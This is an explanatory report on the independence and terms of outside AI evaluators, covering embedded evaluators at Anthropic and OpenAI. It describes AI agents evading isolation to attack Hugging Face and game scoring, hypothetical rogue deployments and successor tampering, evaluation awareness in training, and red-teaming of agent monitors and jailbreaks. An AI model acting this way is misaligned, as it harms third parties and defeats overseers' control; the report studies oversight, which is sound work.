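Suppose an evaluator has 200 conversations about poisons with an unreleased chatbot and gets dangerous answers in six (3%). Seven kinds of dependence could change what the public reads about this result, even if nobody lies.

| Dependence | What could happen to the finding |
|---|---|
| Selection | The company picks another evaluator, whose standard questions don't draw out the dangerous answers |
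| Payment | The evaluator wants another contract, so it calls the answers "rare" and mentions them on page 30 |
| Model credits | The company gives enough free use for only 50 conversations, which leaves a 22% chance of seeing no dangerous answer |
| Ownership | One of the evaluator's shareholders also owns part of the company, or of a rival, and prefers a kind or a harsh report |
| Hope of future access | The evaluator softens its wording so that the company will invite it back |
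| Confidentiality agreement | The evaluator knows that an internal model gave the same answers, but may not reveal it |
| Control of the text | The company's system card reports that the chatbot answered safely in 97% of conversations |

A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to report good news, but an evaluator may still worry that bad news will lose it next year's contract. Declining payment, as METR does, avoids that worry, but the evaluator still needs access, which only the developer of a closed model can supply. An interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side", and blamed the same problem for short testing windows and limited API access.

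### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI has published the most about its usual terms. It offers all its outside assessors direct payment, model credits or both, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline the payment. Assessors also sign nondisclosure agreements. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself, so an evaluator may need permission to describe the conditions it worked under.

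OpenAI reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy before it approves them. A developer can catch evaluators' mistakes, but it can also interpret "accuracy" broadly. If the evaluator in the example called the dangerous answers "common", the company might call that a factual error.

One of the excerpts lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from the version that OpenAI has released to the public. An evaluator who can't get a draft approved could therefore repeat the test on the public product and publish those results. This wouldn't work for a helpful-only model or for a fault that OpenAI had since fixed, and the report would come out after the launch. The same excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, but few people will still care about the model by then.

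OpenAI also has the final say on its system cards, where many readers first see the findings. In September 2026 it set out seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that attackers could copy, but less so for a finding that the company ran its own tests badly.

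A developer can influence an evaluator's methods too. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on how to draw out a model's best performance, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding tool. This probably makes the tests better, and higher scores make a model look more dangerous. But high scores are also good advertising, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in them as well as a safety one.

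Google DeepMind pays evaluators and publishes its own summaries of their findings. Unless the evaluators publish as well, readers can't tell what a summary left out. Anthropic and Meta have said less about the terms of their ordinary pre-release tests. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

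### AEF-1 and the Forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent evaluation, has tried to write common rules in its AEF-1 standard, which comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest. These include shares held by the developer's competitors, and staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

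Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in these rules. The employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at once, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. According to METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites, one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during an assessment of the company. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".

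The rule on control has a similar gap, because it covers the developer but not the developer's rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still do the assessment. Medical bodies can be stricter. Two American heart associations let guideline panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

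The Forum went further in an open letter on 18 September 2026, which more than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies, but most of it would suit any outside evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, control their own text and disclose conflicts of interest. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and offers no reward that depends on their findings.
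2. The company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can talk directly to the company's board. The company can redact text only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
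4. The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and can count on their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

Staff of METR, SecureBio and the nonprofit research lab Transluce signed the letter, and all three organisations could get more work if companies follow it. That is a good reason to look closely at the call for more evaluators, but little reason to dismiss the conditions, because they restrict evaluators as well as companies.

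### Two arrangements measured against the letter

Transluce has disclosed its terms in unusual detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, due to begin in early December 2026. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic ran from August to October. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

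| Condition | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independence | Partly met: no payment, and editorial control with two restrictions; other business with OpenAI unknown | Partly met: no payment and some conflicts disclosed, but Anthropic could redact the text |
| 2. Several viewpoints | Partly met: four organisations, but the first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards | Mostly met: SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, and METR published a disagreement |
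| 3. Transparency | Partly met: terms public and full report to a board committee, but broad redactions | Partly met: METR could describe the redactions, but they were broad; access to the board unknown |
| 4. No retaliation | Unknown; no fee to lose, but OpenAI controls future access | Unknown, for the same reason |
| 5. Employee-like access | Not met, by Transluce's own account | Unknown whether it matched that of senior staff |

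OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible for people who will handle secrets. The letter has no rule about who picks the evaluators, though such a rule was the first condition Seger and colleagues set in 2023. A company could therefore follow all five of the Forum's conditions and still choose only organisations it expected to like.

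The terms on publication are the weakest part of both arrangements. OpenAI can ask for redactions of any non-public information, which is a much wider category than the critical interests in the letter. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's tests caught deception in a released model but missed it in an internal one, the public report would cover only the success. The board's Safety and Security Committee would get the complete report, and Transluce could take complaints directly to the committee. Transluce is also allowed to say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

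Apollo Research negotiated somewhat tighter limits for its own work at OpenAI. Its terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

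*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of METR's assessment of the company. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the start and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

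Anthropic let METR disagree with it publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with full control over the text might well have cut that second point. Still, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, because they know roughly what evidence is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusion.

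### Too close to the companies, or too worried about AI

Critics of the best-known evaluators say they are too close to AI companies, which would lead them to go easy on a model. Critics also say they are too close to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Some of its donors have spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes, so evaluators with this background might overstate those dangers or neglect more ordinary ones. An evaluator could have both faults. For example, it might test thoroughly for the risk of an AI takeover, never test what the chatbot tells lonely teenagers, and trust the company's engineers because they are friends.

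Some evaluators have personal ties to AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, a researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

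Money can also tie evaluators to companies indirectly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if evaluators of BP and Shell were funded this way, and applies a test from METR's own policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

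Many reasonable outsiders would probably trust an evaluator less because of such ties, but that doesn't make its findings false, and neither critic shows that a tie changed a particular result. A donor can also influence a report only through a charity and the evaluator's management, whereas a company can withdraw access directly. METR's disagreement with Anthropic is modest evidence that METR can publish unwelcome conclusions, though it may have felt freer to do so because it agreed that the risk was low.

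Evaluators and companies reply that the field has always been small and that people from AI companies are well suited to testing models. This is a fair argument against banning everyone who once worked at one, but requiring them to disclose past jobs wouldn't deprive the field of any expertise. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and the Forum could easily add a similar question to its checklist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, so at least one company accepts that past jobs matter too.

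### Accenture and the case for paying a consultancy

Complaints about the existing evaluators have given other firms a chance to compete with them. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the established groups too close to the leading companies. Firms such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluate AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, thinks many current evaluations focus on performance and neglect questions such as how often a model writes insecure code.

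On 18 September, the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly but would prefer the money to come from pooled or government sources.

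Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the arrangement conflicts with the Forum's condition against other significant business. Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year and could survive without Anthropic's fees, so the usual worry about a small firm losing its only client doesn't apply. But it also helps businesses adopt AI, and a report that frightened them away from Claude could hurt that business. Still, Accenture knows how businesses use AI, and can probably hire testers much faster than a nonprofit.

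Some paid work isn't meant to check the company. When outsiders only supply skills or staff that a developer lacks, the Frontier Model Forum considers their work less about evaluating safety claims. Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks similar, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Such work may well make the models safer, but a company that lists these helpers among its independent evaluators gives the public a false idea of how much checking has taken place.

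### Nonprofits, paid firms and governments

| Type of evaluator | Examples | Usual funding | Main pressures | Main advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | METR, Transluce | Donations, often with free use of models | Loss of access, donors' interests, social ties | Can refuse fees and publish detailed criticism |
| Paid firm | Accenture, Apollo Research | Customers, who may include the developer | Next contract, other business | Can grow as demand grows |
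| Government institute | UK AISI, CAISI | Taxes | Political priorities, loss of voluntary access | Access to classified knowledge, no need for fees |

Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they still need its cooperation where testing is voluntary. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Any of the three could in principle stop cooperating. Politicians can also interfere, as when a White House request kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI for reasons unrelated to the quality of the institute's work. Governments also keep many findings private, so the public may learn very little even from a test that is independent of the company.

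A nonprofit that takes no fee and can describe its own redactions is probably the best of the three for public accountability, provided it discloses its staff's past jobs and its donors' stakes. Governments are better placed to test for dangers that involve classified information. A paid firm can do a lot of routine testing, but it needs stricter rules about its other business with the developer.

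The pooled fund that Anthropic says it would prefer could remove two of the seven kinds of dependence if an independent body chose and paid the evaluators. Under the Illinois audit law, by contrast, developers will commission their own audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Even a well-run fund wouldn't give evaluators a right to access a closed model, so they would still have reason to stay on good terms with its developer.

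## Evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an independent organisation but has about as much access to an AI company's systems, staff and documents as an employee does. METR placed the first one at Anthropic in March 2026, for three weeks, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host more. Embedded evaluators have found weaknesses that an ordinary test would probably have missed. But their teams have been tiny, and the companies have had a lot of influence over how much of the evidence the public can read.

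### What a test of the finished model misses

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was still testing them internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that an outsider who received the finished model shortly before release would have come too late. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded work itself, but the order of events supports the argument.

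Besides sabotaging research, a misaligned model in internal use might start a "rogue deployment", running inside the company without permission, or tamper with the model that will replace it. How much harm it could do depends on the company as well as the model. Suppose two companies use the same model, and in one task out of 10,000 it tries to copy files it has no reason to copy. The first company keeps its agents away from sensitive files and reads every alert within the hour. The second gives its agents wide permissions and leaves alerts unread over the weekend. An evaluator who tests the model through an API will get the same result for both companies, though the second is in much more danger.

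Some warning signs appear only during training. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the rate at which the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20%, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Charnock and seven co-authors. A model may later learn to omit such thoughts or phrase them innocently, so that they can't be detected in the released version. An evaluator inside the company could compare checkpoints from throughout training and look for the tasks that caused the change.

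Mistakes in training can be just as hard to see from outside. Anthropic has reported that a technical error made rewards in 8% of training episodes depend partly on what the model wrote in its private reasoning. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. An embedded evaluator could look for errors that a company has missed or kept quiet about.

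Evaluators could in principle do much of this work remotely, but the company would have to expose sensitive systems over the internet or build copies of them. Evaluators would have trouble telling whether a copy matched the live system, which changes whenever the company adds models, tools or permissions.

### One researcher at Anthropic

In the March pilot, a METR researcher red-teamed some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrain its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best evidence so far that working inside a company helps evaluators find weaknesses, since a capable tester with only an API would have had little chance of finding this one.

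The pilot was also very small. It covered only some of the relevant systems, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to some of its own staff (METR, 2026). The public got a fuller account in May as part of a larger study.

### Four companies in the Frontier Risk Report

That study was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Only the work at Anthropic was an embedded assessment, but all four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. Each company also answered a detailed questionnaire about how it uses and monitors AI.

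According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but were still too clumsy at important steps to do serious damage. The second judgement applies to the models of early 2026, and the best models have improved considerably since.

According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could use. They could not approve or reject the public report as a whole. METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, but said that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions.

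Companies could also withdraw from the exercise silently. This right probably helped METR recruit four competitors for something nobody had tried before. But readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left, and a company is most likely to leave when it expects bad news. The four that stayed may therefore look better than the industry as a whole.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized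 message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The three investigators could not read all the evidence, which included some 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents cost roughly $400,000 in API credits and were often unreliable. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but agreed to further visits so that the investigators could clarify questions and fix limitations in earlier drafts.

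OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause. Six days was enough to produce a useful account of what the agents did and why they seemed to do it, but not to answer those harder questions.

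On 22 October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood, had spent three weeks testing those systems with deep access, and they too found gaps in the company's oversight. Embedded testers have now found weaknesses in the monitoring of AI agents at each of the two leading companies they have examined, so it would be surprising if the companies that nobody has examined had none.

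### The promises of September 2026

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to ongoing embedded evaluation. In the main passage, which Gyges quotes, he says evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei promised them desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support without committing their companies to anything. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter and the White House Accord came later that month, though a company can meet the Accord's terms with an auditor who isn't embedded.

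Anthropic's deal with Accenture is part of Amodei's commitment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about releasing them and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

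On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

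### What METR has published since

METR's two documents on Anthropic from 5 November, the assessment of research acceleration and the review of the company's risk report, are an imperfect test of the new promises because the work began before Amodei made his commitment. According to Bot Mutiny, it ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

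METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. News coverage dropped some of these qualifications. For instance, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

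The review shows more clearly what an insider can add, because METR could read both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but nobody outside Anthropic could have known from it how close the estimate was to two.

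Neither document covers most of what Amodei promised. Neither is a general check on whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments or a report on its incidents. As of early December, METR listed no risk assessment exercise later than the one that ended in October. It would be unfair to call this a broken promise after seven weeks, because if the October team reported every three months, its first report would be due in mid-January 2027.

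### Seven questions for companies and evaluators

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the choices a company and its evaluators must make before they begin. The table lists the options and the paper's recommendations.

| Question | Options | Recommended choice |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the controls and permissions that restrain those agents; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
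| How do they gather information? | Direct access to systems; contact with staff; internal documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they have finished; continuously | Continuously, with flexible periods as a stopgap |
| When do assessments happen? | When the company likes; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes; otherwise a schedule plus follow-ups after such events |
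| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | All four, agreed in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | No set person; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | The senior employee first, then the board; in time, government for the worst unresolved cases |

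Because the paper is concerned with AI that companies use themselves, evaluators would check whether a company notices when an agent misbehaves and reacts in time, how much damage the agent could do if nobody noticed, and whether the model tends to misbehave in the first place. They would also ask alignment researchers whether today's safety techniques will still work in three, six and twelve months. These checks would not cover most harm to customers, so embedded evaluation would not replace the tests that SecureBio or UK AISI run before a release.

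The three sources of information are useful mainly as checks on one another. Suppose monitoring catches 90% of bad behaviour according to an internal document, but only 60% in an evaluator's fresh test. An engineer then explains that the original test left out one department's agents. An evaluator with only the document would have believed the 90% figure, while one with only the test might have blamed their own method.

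A fixed stay is easy to plan, but its length is hard to get right because evaluators can't judge how much time they need until they understand the systems. The stay at OpenAI was planned for two days and lasted six. The paper favors resident inspectors instead. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each plant, and US slaughterhouses can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. The case for a permanent presence is arguably stronger at AI companies, because their internal systems change much faster than a power station's.

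If evaluators can't stay permanently, someone has to decide when they come back. A company that decides case by case may invite them when it expects good results. Scheduled visits avoid that but give the company time to prepare. Visits after an incident focus on what needs attention, but often only the company knows that an incident has happened. Unannounced visits, which are normal in food hygiene inspection, show everyday conditions best, but they would be expensive to arrange because evaluators need vetting, devices and supervision before they can see anything sensitive.

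The terms should let evaluators request access that nobody foresaw they would need, and should require the company to give a reason if it refuses. The paper also recommends legal protection for good-faith work within the agreed scope, along with measures such as disclosure of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a company they assessed or one of its competitors. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

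The hardest choice is how to handle publication. Like the Forum's letter, the paper says evaluators should control the text, with only narrow redactions. It also says the company should publish which recommendations it will follow. But it discusses an exit clause, which would let a company block the findings as long as the public learned that the review had happened, when, and for what purpose. The paper suggests that such a clause might encourage companies to take part, though its final recommendations call for guarantees that companies can't block publication. Those guarantees are the better choice, because an exit clause lets companies block the reports that the public most needs. The silent withdrawal in the Frontier Risk Report was weaker than this clause, because it did not require any notice that the review had taken place.

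METR's public account of the March pilot describes no formal procedure for escalating a dispute if Anthropic refused to fix a weakness. Under the paper's proposal, evaluators could take such a dispute to a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This only helps if the body has the power to overrule management and is independent enough to use it.

### Four levels of assurance

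The pilots also raise the question of how much confidence an assessment can justify. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, before any of the pilots. They want auditors to look at the company as a whole, including its security and its decision-making, since a safe model can become dangerous in a careless company. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how deeply auditors look, for how long, and how far they have to take the company's word:

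- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems, with limited access and a good deal of reliance on information from the company.
- **AAL-2** goes further into the company's internal practices and non-public records, so auditors depend less on its own statements.
- **AAL-3** adds more sustained scrutiny and stronger checks against the possibility that the company is hiding something.
- **AAL-4** is continuous verification, designed to work even if the company actively tries to deceive its auditors.

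Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The METR pilots seem to fall between the two. The evaluators examined internal practices that no API test could reach, but each pilot was short and covered a narrow subject, and the evaluators relied on the company for much of their data. OpenAI, for example, supplied the transcripts that the investigators read. A company could probably have misled such a small team, although nothing suggests that either company tried.

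The scale is useful because "embedded" describes where evaluators work, not how much they can verify. An evaluator who works in the company's office but sees only selected documents might provide no more assurance than one who works remotely.

### Trade secrets

In some ways, companies can protect secrets better on their own premises, where they can issue the laptops, log what evaluators open and screen anything that leaves the building. But evaluators who walk around an office overhear conversations and notice projects that have nothing to do with their work, and employees may tell them more over lunch than in a formal interview.

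To guard against leaks, METR already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that evaluators with a strict waiting period before joining a rival could in some respects be a smaller risk than a company's own employees, who may be free to join one directly.

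Evaluators face a greater difficulty when they want to publish. Apollo Research suggests that a third party can study sensitive internals and report only its conclusion, which would make a company's claims more credible without revealing how the company trains its models. METR's heavily redacted November assessment came close to this. It protected Anthropic's secrets, but it offers very little to a reader who doubts METR's judgement.

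### Evaluators who grow close to their hosts

An evaluator who shares an office with the company's engineers for months is likely to befriend them, and may then give them the benefit of the doubt. Rotating evaluators would help, but each new one would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. The paper's other remedy is to have the evaluator's colleagues outside the company review the findings, but secrecy rules may prevent them from seeing the evidence. After the March pilot, only some of METR's staff saw the report on Anthropic, and the version they saw was redacted.

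Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. That power doesn't necessarily make METR lenient. In May 2026, two months after its researcher had worked at Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. An evaluator who had grown too close to the company would probably have raised the problem privately. But the visit had lasted only three weeks, and a team that stays for years will face more temptation to be lenient.

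### Tiny teams

The March pilot took three weeks of one person's time, and the Hugging Face investigation took at most 18 working days on site. The later test of OpenAI's monitoring took up to six weeks of work, and the autumn assessment at Anthropic took about 27 weeks. The total is roughly 40 weeks, less than one employee works in a year, across two of the most valuable AI companies. The two resident inspectors at a single American nuclear plant together work more than that each year.

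AI tools can read some of the material for a small team, but the Hugging Face investigation shows that this can be expensive and unreliable. More money will help, but evaluators were already scarce, and anyone who moves into a company's office can't run pre-release tests elsewhere. More embedded evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore mean less outside testing of their competitors in the short run.

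### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that this access produces useful results. Working inside the company doesn't give evaluators a reliable way to measure danger. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and evaluators' independence, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Her employer is in talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so she is not arguing against the practice.

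How much the objection matters depends on what evaluators are trying to establish. Access led directly to strong evidence of weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, because the METR researcher who found them could demonstrate them and Anthropic's engineers could check them. The evidence was less clear when METR estimated how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. More access might have narrowed the range of 1.1 to 2.9 somewhat, but METR also needed better measurements, which Anthropic did not have either.

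## Researchers and communities who are not invited

Anyone with an account can test a closed model after its release, but a researcher without an invitation sees only what customers see and can lose access at any time. Many of the most useful tests break the developer's terms of service. Companies have adopted parts of a 2024 proposal to protect such research. The bounties that pay most for dangerous faults require participants to keep their findings secret. Uninvited researchers still do most of the detailed work on bias and other social effects, which the best-known invited evaluators seldom study.

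### Testing with a customer's account

An uninvited researcher works through an ordinary account or the public API, so she sees the product that the public uses, unlike an evaluator with an early checkpoint. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many faults that outsiders found in released models, including jailbreaks that work through less widely spoken languages and ways to fine-tune away a model's safety training through the developer's API without detection.

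Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers more often in Zulu than in English. She has to ask it for dangerous answers, which the developer's usage policy forbids. The developer's software may not be able to distinguish her from someone who wants to use the answers. If it closes her account, she also loses access for her other projects.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. These cases most often involved Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who studied how the generator reproduced other people's work, without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is difficult if the company has blocked the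 old credit card and email address. Midjourney later changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over this kind of research. Of seven companies that Longpre and colleagues examined, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

Researchers also risk lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get round technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear how these laws apply to jailbreaks, but when The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne,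 which runs bounty programmes for other companies, points out that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

Worried researchers may choose milder attacks or share their results only with people they know. Longpre and colleagues base this claim on informal conversations among people who did such research anyway, so they can't say how many others gave up. They also note that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. Still, a researcher planning a two-year project can't rely on going unnoticed.

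Some researchers avoid the risk of a ban by working on open-weight models, although Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended access for anyone who used the model's output in an intellectual property lawsuit. Even if researchers who study closed models are not banned, the developer may change or retire the model before they finish.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would not sue people who do good-faith research and follow its rules for reporting faults, and it would waive any terms of service that forbid the research. Under the technical one, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

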